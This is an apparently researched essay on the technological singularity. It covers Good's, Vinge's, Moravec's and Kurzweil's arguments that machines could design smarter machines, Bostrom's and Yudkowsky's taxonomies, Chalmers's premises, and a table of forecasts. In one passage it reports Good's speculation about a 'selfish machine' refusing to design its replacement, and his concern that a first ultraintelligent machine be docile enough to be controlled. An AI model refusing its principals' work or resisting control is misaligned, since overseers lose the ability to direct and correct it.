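# The technological singularity: whether machines could build ever smarter machines, and whether humans could understand them

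## What does "the technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which machines more intelligent than people drive progress, and progress becomes so fast or so strange that earlier ways of forecasting fail. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term in the 1980s and 1990s, building on an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. The idea usually combines two claims. The first is that a machine more intelligent than any human could design a machine more intelligent than itself, which could do the same, with each step faster than the last. The second is that people could not understand the minds at the end of this series. Writers often conflate these with other claims, so people arguing about "the singularity" may mean different things by it.

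### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, often because its value grows without limit. Take the quantity 1/(10 − t), with t in years. It equals 1 after nine years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99 years, and at year ten it has no value because division by zero is undefined. This is called a finite-time singularity because the quantity grows without limit as it approaches a definite date. By contrast, a quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every year, becomes enormous but is finite on every date.

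Physicists use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, give infinite values. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. The event horizon is a boundary some distance out from the centre. No light escapes from behind it, so an outside observer cannot see in. Writers on the technological singularity borrow both ideas and sometimes confuse them. A commenter on the online post *FAI FAQ draft* pointed out that physics still works at the horizon and breaks down only at or near the singularity.

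The earliest use of the word for human history that Vinge knew of comes from a memorial article. Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with his friend, one of the founders of game theory and of modern computing, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. Humanity seemed, Ulam wrote, to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, a year after von Neumann's death, and he does not say which of them chose the word. His sentence follows directly on a worry of von Neumann's that people might one day stop valuing abstract science. It contains nothing about machines that think, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata. ("Essential singularity" also has a technical meaning, a point near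 which a function takes almost every possible value. Both men knew it, but Ulam gives no sign of wanting more than a metaphor.)

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted the remark and noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered the creation of superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He allowed for routes to superhuman intelligence other than AI. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become so closely linked to computers that the two together counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

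Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge explained that he had taken the word from general relativity, for the idea of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite, and he conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg observes that people have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they took the mathematical meaning literally. He lists nine meanings and finds few if any defenders of the one in which progress goes to infinity. Another of the nine, the moment when progress is fastest and starts to slow down, is nearly the opposite of Vinge's.

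### The basic terms

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Good's older term for much the same thing was "ultraintelligent machine". A chess program does not qualify, because it excels at only one task. Nobody has specified how wide a range of tasks a superintelligence must master, or how far it must surpass the best humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the term its best-known definition, and Wilks (2019), a critic of his, points out that Bostrom himself concedes the definition is vague.

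Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is of human quality but runs much faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through a year of thought in about half a minute. A strongly superhuman mind is better in quality. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked readers to imagine speeding up a dog's mind enormously. He doubted that even a thousand years of the dog's thoughts would amount to one human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak kind. The distinction matters most for whether people could understand such minds. Someone with enough patience could in principle follow a fast human-like mind one step at a time, but patience may not help at all with a mind that uses ideas no human can form.

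Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to sustain and accelerate itself. A company whose AI writes some of the code for its successor has recursive self-improvement, but not necessarily an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, compares an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement set off only half of another, the first would lead to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. The process would die out after adding the equivalent of one extra improvement.

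Intelligence explosions may also differ in what the machines have to improve. Forethought's recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three kinds. In a software explosion, better AI programs are enough to keep the acceleration going. In an "AI-technology" explosion, the machines must also improve chip designs, and in a "full-stack" explosion, they must improve chip production as well. These feedback loops run at different speeds, since training a new model takes much less time than building a factory.

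### The 1998 exchange

Much of the best early criticism of Vinge comes from one event. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined any single point for long. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, and 13 did. His announcement, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), limited each comment to 1,500 words. Vinge replied to all of them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the email list of the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about using technology to overcome human limits.

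The thirteen commentators were Hanson, Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, the physicist Michael Nielsen, the philosopher Max More, the novelists Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, and four other writers on the future, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan. Hanson had also invited Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec, but none of the three is among them. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments fifteen years later.

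Most of the people who chose to write already thought intelligent machines likely, so they were not a cross-section of scientific opinion. Vinge noticed the effect on their objections. In his earlier conversations, people had most often objected that nobody could make a machine equal to a human. In this exchange, they most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The exchange is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can build such machines, but a much better guide to what would follow if someone did.

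In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, Vinge (1998) remarked that discussion of his work tended to spread to quite different topics, and he reduced his thesis to two claims. The first was that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. "Less understandable" is much milder than "unknowable", the word his critics had attacked.

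### Bostrom's three claims

In his comment, Bostrom distinguished three claims that people called the singularity, and named them superintelligence, verticality and unpredictability. Superintelligence is the claim that someone will build minds far beyond the human level. Verticality is the claim that change will then become extremely fast, so that a graph of progress rises almost straight up. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know beforehand what comes afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but whether one is true doesn't determine whether the others are.

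If engineers built a mind well beyond the best living scientist, it might still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to deliver parts, and it would need people with money to cooperate. Its effects might then spread over fifty years, slowly enough for newspapers to follow, and outsiders who knew what its builders wanted from it might forecast them reasonably well. That would be superintelligence without verticality or unpredictability. During the email discussion, Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity* that many people will accept that minds far beyond ours could appear over a billion years, but that Vinge differs from them in expecting the transformation within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Arguing that such minds are possible does not by itself support that timetable.

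Verticality could also occur on its own. If engineers learned to copy a human mind as a program, at ordinary human quality and speed, a firm could run a million copies of its best designer. Sandberg's review of growth models suggests that copyable minds would make extremely rapid growth likely, yet no single mind would outthink a gifted human. Since the copies would want roughly what people want, economists might foresee a fair amount of what they did. Powerful tools without extra minds are a less convincing example. Bostrom considered machines that build things molecule by molecule and expected fast progress from them but no singularity. Vinge agreed, because he thought the tools and design problems would grow so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

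The future can be unpredictable even without intelligent machines. Small errors in weather measurements grow so quickly that nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day a year from now. Politics and markets might be unpredictable in the same way, even if technology advanced at its usual pace and nothing was more intelligent than a person.

Bostrom asked what people should say if superintelligence and verticality came true but unpredictability did not. They could say that the singularity had happened and Vinge was mistaken about its nature, or that it had not happened. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past one another. He thought unpredictability did not belong in the definition, partly because he doubted that it was true. Vinge treated verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence, "mostly by analogy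 with past progress". That may be right, but it is a further claim beyond superintelligence itself, and he supports it there only with an analogy.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Nine years after the exchange, Yudkowsky sorted writers on the singularity into three schools. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

The accelerating change school holds that because technology helps people make more technology, more change lies ahead than the recent past suggests. In its strong form, it holds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict roughly when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky places the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil in this school. He does not place Moravec, but Moravec's projections of steadily improving computer hardware put him closest to Kurzweil.

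The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet throughout their history, and that a future with something more intelligent in it will differ in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, you would have to play chess at its level. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* explains the school's name by comparison with a black hole. People now cannot see past the arrival of superintelligence, just as an observer cannot see past a black hole's event horizon.

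The intelligence explosion school includes Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop becomes a chain reaction that runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and produces superintelligence before it reaches any physical limit.

Yudkowsky's main point is that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the year 2099 contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because it requires guessing what superhuman minds will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, which holds that progress leaves the old curve as soon as faster minds take over the research. Kurzweil, Vinge and Good therefore cannot all be right in the strong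 sense, and evidence for one may be evidence against another. For example, a smooth curve that continued for decades after superhuman AI would support Kurzweil and count against the other two.

A single author can draw on more than one school. Vinge's 1993 essay quotes Good's argument at length and relies on Moravec's hardware estimates, and Sandberg remarks that it uses several meanings of the word at once. Usage is still inconsistent. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, he also described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That description matches the accelerating change school, and someone could accept all of it while rejecting both Good's and Vinge's views. Philosophers have tended to favour the intelligence explosion meaning. Thorstad (2024), who writes as a critic, defines the singularity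 as a fundamental discontinuity in human history, after which our fate depends largely on how we deal with artificial agents. His definition does not require those agents to be beyond our understanding.

### The two questions

All these definitions raise two separate questions. If people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, will a series of ever more intelligent machines follow? And could people understand what such a series produced? The answer to both could be yes, because even machines at the end of a long series might be able to explain themselves to us. It is also possible that nobody would understand the first superhuman machine, and that it would never build a better one.

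## Why did Good, Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil expect machines to build smarter machines?

Good, Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil expected machines to take over the design of their successors, but for different reasons. Good reasoned from what intelligence includes, and Vinge from how fast a mind can try things out. Moravec estimated how much computing a brain does and when that much would become cheap. Kurzweil extended a trend that he traced back to the first living cells. Evidence against one of these arguments may therefore not weaken another.

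### Design as an intellectual activity

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

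How much follows from this depends on what "surpass" means. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the best machine that human engineers had ever designed. If surpassing those engineers means designing something better than their best, the machine can improve on itself by definition, but nobody could tell whether it was ultraintelligent until it had done so. If it means doing the same design work faster and with fewer mistakes, the machine might only manage to build copies of itself. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument with an explicit premise to cover this step.

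Good had sketched the practical steps three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He wrote that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only a million of those years were in human form. The main problem might therefore be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers who managed that could probably match a baby's latent intelligence at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than any science ever had.

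The cost of the last step, from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence, matters a great deal. In the 1965 paper, Good answered the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no calculation to support that figure. If ultraintelligence instead cost a thousand times as much, the first human-level machine might have no successor for decades.

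Good had a reason to think that intelligence could exceed the human level. In a note to the 1962 essay, he suggested that the human body limits the brain. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and a larger head would make people top-heavy. A machine would not share those limits. He also considered a less encouraging explanation, that a brain with too many neurons runs into problems of organisation it cannot overcome, as firms and countries can when they grow too large. He found the bodily explanation more acceptable, but had no experiment that could decide between them.

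In the same essay, Good considered two ways the series might fail to start. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, in which case he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Machines might also hit a ceiling and turn out to be only "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating and writing uninspired poetry. He thought such a ceiling was unlikely, but if it existed, he hoped specially bred human geniuses might find a way to break through it. An editor's note at the end of the essay adds that some scientific problems may be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make much progress on them.

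Good's picture of the first ultraintelligent machine has aged well. He expected it to be a very large artificial neural network, with many parts working at once, that learned from positive and negative reinforcement and was very good with ordinary language. But his argument doesn't depend on any of this. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use.

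### Trying things out in the head

Vinge credited Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway" and added a reason why it should be fast. Animals can adapt and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works. In natural selection, Vinge wrote, "the world acts as its own simulator". If a new predator arrives, a species of antelope becomes faster only as the slow ones die over many generations. People can simulate the world in their heads. Someone who wants to cross a river can imagine five ways of doing it and reject four without trying them. Vinge estimated that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought that machines running the same kind of simulation at much higher speed would put us in a regime as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals. He saw no reason why their progress would not include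 making still more intelligent entities in still less time.

The shift from natural selection to human thought as the source of new solutions is a weaker precedent for machine intelligence than it looks. That shift changed the method, because people, unlike evolution, can foresee results. Running human-style thinking a thousand times faster on a computer would change only the speed. Vinge called this weak superhumanity, and he thought the strong kind mattered more.

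An imagined trial is also only as accurate as the knowledge it relies on. A chess program can play out a game internally because it has the complete rules, but a chemist who wants to know whether a new drug harms the liver eventually has to test it on animals or people. A faster mind might learn more from each experiment, but it would still have to wait for the results. The argument therefore applies best to problems that a computer can simulate accurately. These include much of the software and chip design that self-improvement requires, because engineers can test a program by running it and a circuit by modelling it.

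Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence, and thought close partnership between people and computers was probably much easier than pure AI because, in people, evolution has already solved the hardest problems. Someone with a PhD and a good workstation, he wrote, could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, better software for group work, and direct connections to nerves and brains. Even a link of 100 bits per second, he wrote, would greatly help stroke victims. He thought the internet, which was growing fastest of all, might bring about the singularity first. Good had also expected the best intellectual work to come from such partnerships until someone built an ultraintelligent machine.

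Having several routes makes it more likely that one succeeds, but not all of them would lead to an accelerating series. If biologists improved the brains of human embryos, they would wait about twenty years for the children to grow up and join the research, whereas a better computer program could start work on its successor the day it was finished.

Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which he thought every route except biology depended. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like that for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also doubted that governments could stop it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that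 a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He kept the same dates in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), his notes for a talk.

Vinge also described what people would see if the singularity never came, which few forecasters do. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, the best computers of the time might be ten billion times too weak. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex chip design. People would have very powerful machines, but none that ever "woke up". Progress would end, and people would probably remember the period as a golden age.

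Processor clock speeds did stop rising around 2005, but the cause was heat, and manufacturers responded by putting more processors on each chip. Total computing power kept growing, and engineers handed more of the design work to software, so the failure Vinge described has not appeared. That removes one reason for doubt, although hardware can improve for decades without anyone using it to build a superhuman mind.

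### A brain's worth of computing

Moravec came to the subject by trying to make robots see. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s his laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision, and concluded that the work of a whole nervous system was much further out of reach. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, nobody could use hardware trends to predict when intelligent machines would arrive, because nobody can predict when theoretical breakthroughs will come.

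In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina is part of the brain, biologists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it seems to process about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or one billion, instructions a second. The whole brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied by that number to get 100 trillion instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

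Moravec estimated the brain's memory separately from its speed. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which would hold 100 million megabytes at one byte each. Well-balanced computers have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, and his two estimates for the brain happen to have the same ratio.

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is the one from the retina to the whole brain. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. If computing power depends on the number of neurons instead of their volume, the brain is equivalent to one million MIPS, a hundred times less. In *Mind Children* (1988), he had given an estimate in between, about 10 million MIPS.

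If computing power doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold error in estimating the brain's power shifts the predicted date by only ten years. Even the ten-billion-fold shortfall that Vinge mentioned would delay it by only about fifty years. People who trust the trend therefore tend not to worry about the exact power of the brain. But this makes the prediction depend almost entirely on the trend, which would have to continue through those extra fifty years.

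Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same, about one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Since Deep Blue played about as well as Garry Kasparov, the estimate implied that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, which Moravec found plausible. But he had no independent measure of Kasparov's efficiency, and would probably have found one-tenth or one-hundredth plausible too. Later programs weakened the check further. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. The computing power needed for chess depends so heavily on the program that it reveals little about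 the power of a brain.

The same conversion, at 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, puts a housefly with 100,000 neurons at about 100 MIPS, roughly the power of the computer that steered Carnegie Mellon's experimental self-driving van. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec predicted four generations of general-purpose robots: lizard-like machines with a few thousand MIPS around 2010, mouse-like ones with 100,000 MIPS around 2020, monkey-like ones with a few million around 2030, and human-like ones with 100 million around 2040.

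Moravec expected software to keep up with hardware, and he cited thirty years of robot vision as evidence. Programs could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, track complicated grey patches with 10 MIPS and follow a road with 100 MIPS. He blamed AI's slow progress on a shortage of computing. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS, because research groups shared machines or bought cheaper ones. By 1998 the typical program ran on 500 MIPS. Events since then have mostly supported his view over McCarthy's. Neural networks trained with a method from the 1980s began to outperform other approaches in the early 2010s, after researchers ran them on fast graphics chips with far more data. New designs also helped, so this does not show that hardware alone was enough.

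To estimate when machines would match the brain, Moravec asked when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, but he argued that nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would match the brain's power before 2030.

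Moravec thought machines were already helping to design machines. He wrote that as engineers automated more of computer design, the time needed to produce a new generation fell from two years in the early 1980s to less than nine months. He also thought robots would have an advantage over animals, because each animal has to learn for itself, while engineers can train one machine for years and copy the result into thousands of others. He had long expected machines to eventually carry on this process without people. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (written in 1978), he concluded that intelligent machines might completely replace evolution by DNA and random mutation with a much faster process. *Mind Children* describes machines that maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without human help.

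Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social life on the peaks, because these last abilities have been evolving the longest. Designing circuits and writing programs are recent human activities, so they presumably lie low down. If so, machines could take over the design of machines well before they could do physical tasks such as clearing a table.

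### Feedback through the history of technology

Kurzweil introduced his law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and gave its premises in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He thinks evolution speeds up because it uses the best methods from each stage to create the next. The first cells took billions of years to develop, Homo sapiens took hundreds of thousands, and a major technical change now takes only a few years. He sees technology as the continuation of biological evolution by other means.

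He adds another feedback, in which people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself grows. His remaining premise is that any particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually runs out, and a different method then takes over.

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the speed that $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Five technologies had produced the growth in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the fifth. He expected it to end by 2019 and something else to replace it.

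Kurzweil's broader claims are harder to measure. He holds that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure seems to come from crediting each decade with the rate reached at its end. If the rate doubles smoothly over each decade, the total is about 14,800 years. The difference hardly matters, because technical progress has no unit of measurement. An engineer can count instructions per second, but nobody can count how much more important the web was than the railway. People also remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so almost any list of milestones makes history look as if it were speeding up. Kurzweil later answered that fifteen separate lists showed the same pattern, but nearly all their compilers lived in roughly the same era and could easily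 share the bias.

In Kurzweil's argument, smarter machines appear when technology begins to improve the minds that make it. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than a scientist today. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would invent, among other things, a way to become still more intelligent. Once they were a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour. He expects most of these scientists to be people whose brains are largely non-biological, so for him the smarter machines include our future selves. He also says that the growth rate stays finite and only looks infinite to people who can't keep up.

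Kurzweil believes the loop has already begun. Stating his law for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he observed that engineers assembled the first computers by hand from paper designs, while computers now worked out many of the details of the next generation. He expected the acceleration to continue when technology "takes full control of its own progression". According to the subheading of his *Scientific American* article, *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, our creations will eclipse us, and their creations will eventually eclipse them.

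*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's two best-known predictions. He expects an AI to match people at every task by 2029, and people to have merged with their machines by 2045, becoming, in effect, a billion times more intelligent. He calls this merger the Singularity. His latest book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates but states his law of accelerating returns more modestly, as a claim mainly about information technologies, which become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

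### If computers stopped improving

Good's argument doesn't depend on chips getting faster or cheaper, because it requires only one ultraintelligent machine, built by any means at any price. He deliberately left transistors out of his paper. He did use hardware to guess at dates, but his mistake there affects only his timetable. He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980, when the Cray-1, one of the fastest machines of the time, ran at 80 million.

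A permanent stall in computing would weaken Kurzweil's argument much more, because computing is the best-documented case of the feedback he describes. He would then have little reason to expect the same feedback to keep raising intelligence. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would stand, but a machine that matched it might never become cheap enough to be worth building. Vinge would have to give up his predicted dates, and he had already said that if hardware levelled off, it would be a sign that the singularity was not coming. His comparison between imagination and natural selection would still apply to any fast mind that someone managed to build.

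Good's argument is harder to refute than the others, but it predicts less. It describes what would happen if people built a certain machine, so waiting cannot show that it is wrong, whereas Kurzweil's law makes predictions that people can check every year.

### Whether a trend needs a cause

Kurzweil's critics have mostly objected that a trend doesn't explain what would keep it going. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues that natural growth follows an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then flattens as it approaches a limit. If one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and another starts the same way but has a ceiling of one million, the first reaches 1,024 after ten years and the second reaches 1,023. Someone who saw only those ten years could not tell which curve they were on. After twenty years the first has passed a million, while the second has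 reached about 512,000. After thirty, the first exceeds a billion and the second has almost stopped growing.

Kurzweil agrees that each method follows an S-shaped curve, but he replies that a new method takes over as the old one flattens, as has already happened several times in computing. Moravec makes a similar point from the history of chips. In the mid-1970s experienced engineers published detailed reasons why miniaturisation was about to end, including overheating, atoms that crept through the crystal and the wavelength of the light used to print the circuits. Solutions already existed in research laboratories, companies paid to develop them once they needed them, and progress sped up. This is good evidence against trusting any particular announcement of the end, but it does not show that there will always be another method. Airliners also switched from propellers to jets as engineers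 reached the limits of propellers, yet they cruise today at about the speed of the jets of 1960, even though engineers have had better tools every decade since.

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves took the objection further, arguing that Kurzweil's law describes past rates of progress and may not continue to hold. They also expected brain research to slow because each discovery reveals more structure to explain, an effect they called the "complexity brake." Kurzweil replied that many scientific laws describe predictable totals of unpredictable events. The pressure of a gas, for example, is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He also argued that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which holds a fairly small amount of information, so much of the brain's structure must consist of repeated patterns.

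The comparison with gases gives Kurzweil's forecast less support than it needs. Physicists can derive the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules, and the derivation shows when the law will fail. Kurzweil does explain his trend, by arguing that better tools help people make better tools and that success attracts money. But those premises don't determine whether computing power should double every year or every ten years, or how long the doubling should continue, so he had to read the doubling times off the graph. The dispute about the brain has mattered less than either side expected, because engineers built the AI systems of the 2020s by training neural networks on enormous amounts of data, without first working out how the brain works.

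His claim that the growth rate itself keeps growing is the easiest part to test. Computing power has continued to grow quickly, but the growth has not kept accelerating. Moravec put the computing available to one AI program at 500 MIPS in 1998. In 2025 the chip company Nvidia began selling a graphics card for home computers, the RTX 5090, which does about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. If one operation counts as one instruction, that is 100 million MIPS, which means computing power doubled 17 to 18 times in 27 years, or about once every 18 months. If it had kept doubling every year, as both men observed it doing around 2000, the figure would be more than 600 times higher. If anything, the comparison overstates the growth, because a graphics card can reach its full speed only on tasks that it can split into many parallel parts.

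### The dates so far

The dates of some forecasts have passed. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil also predicted that in 2009 computers would "disappear" and glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto our retinas.

| Forecast | Source | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that design much better machines by 1978 | Good, 1962 | Missed |
| Human equivalence perhaps by the 1980s | *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, 1978 | Missed |
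| An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, "more probable than not" | Good, 1965 | Did not happen |
| Full-immersion virtual reality from glasses and contact lenses by 2009 | Kurzweil | Missed |
| Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Vinge, 1993 | Open until the end of 2030 |
| 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030 | Moravec, 1998 | Met for speed, missed so far for memory |
| AI that can do everything a person can do by 2029 | Kurzweil, in *Machines of Loving Grace* | Open |
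| A billionfold increase in intelligence by 2045 | Kurzweil, in *Machines of Loving Grace* | Open |

The early forecasts were all decades too soon. Good's forecast for 2000 is a partial exception, because "more probable than not" can still mean nearly even odds of failing. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is more demanding than people often assume, because a machine that can do everything any human can do has to repair a boiler and nurse a patient as well as write and calculate.

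Moravec's hardware forecast has been the most accurate. Nvidia's card went on sale at about $2,000, which after inflation is close to his forecast of $1,000 in 1998 dollars. But it has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about one three-thousandth of what he thought a human mind would need. Robots have fallen further behind his forecasts than computers have. In 2010, nobody was selling a general-purpose robot with the abilities of a lizard, although computers with the few thousand MIPS he thought it needed were common and cheap.

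## Does one smarter machine lead to an unlimited series of smarter machines?

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) split the argument for this into separate premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. How quickly the machines would follow one another is a separate question, since a series could go very far over centuries or make almost no progress in a thousand generations within a year.

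### The three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He uses "AI++" for superintelligence, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", which are things like wars, shortages or a decision to stop that keep intelligent systems from using their abilities.

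The premise that there will be AI covers only human-level AI. Chalmers supports it by arguing that the brain is a machine that people could eventually copy in software, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight.

Whether people can get from AI to AI+ depends on how they build the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level minds, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at conceiving them. Copying a brain isn't extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. But programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers who trained a machine to the human level could probably improve the training. One modest improvement would be enough to reach AI+.

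Good's argument covers the step from AI+ to AI++, where machines do the designing. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, which Chalmers calls δ (delta). If its extra intelligence makes it a correspondingly better designer, it can build a machine that exceeds its own intelligence by at least δ. That machine can do the same, and enough steps of at least δ add up to AI++. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, is that any increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in skill at designing intelligent systems.

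The series doesn't have to be unlimited to reach superintelligence. Chalmers treats δ as a ratio and suggests that a hundred times human intelligence might count as superintelligence. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation passes that level. The proportionality thesis could then fail for every later machine, or for every other type of machine, and the conclusion would still hold.

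### When the gains shrink

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied in a second paper called *The Singularity*, which answers 26 commentaries on the first. He said his definitions already exclude this case, because each machine must exceed the last by at least δ. That answers the objection logically, but the disagreement then becomes whether each machine will be able to build a successor that much better than itself, which a definition can't settle.

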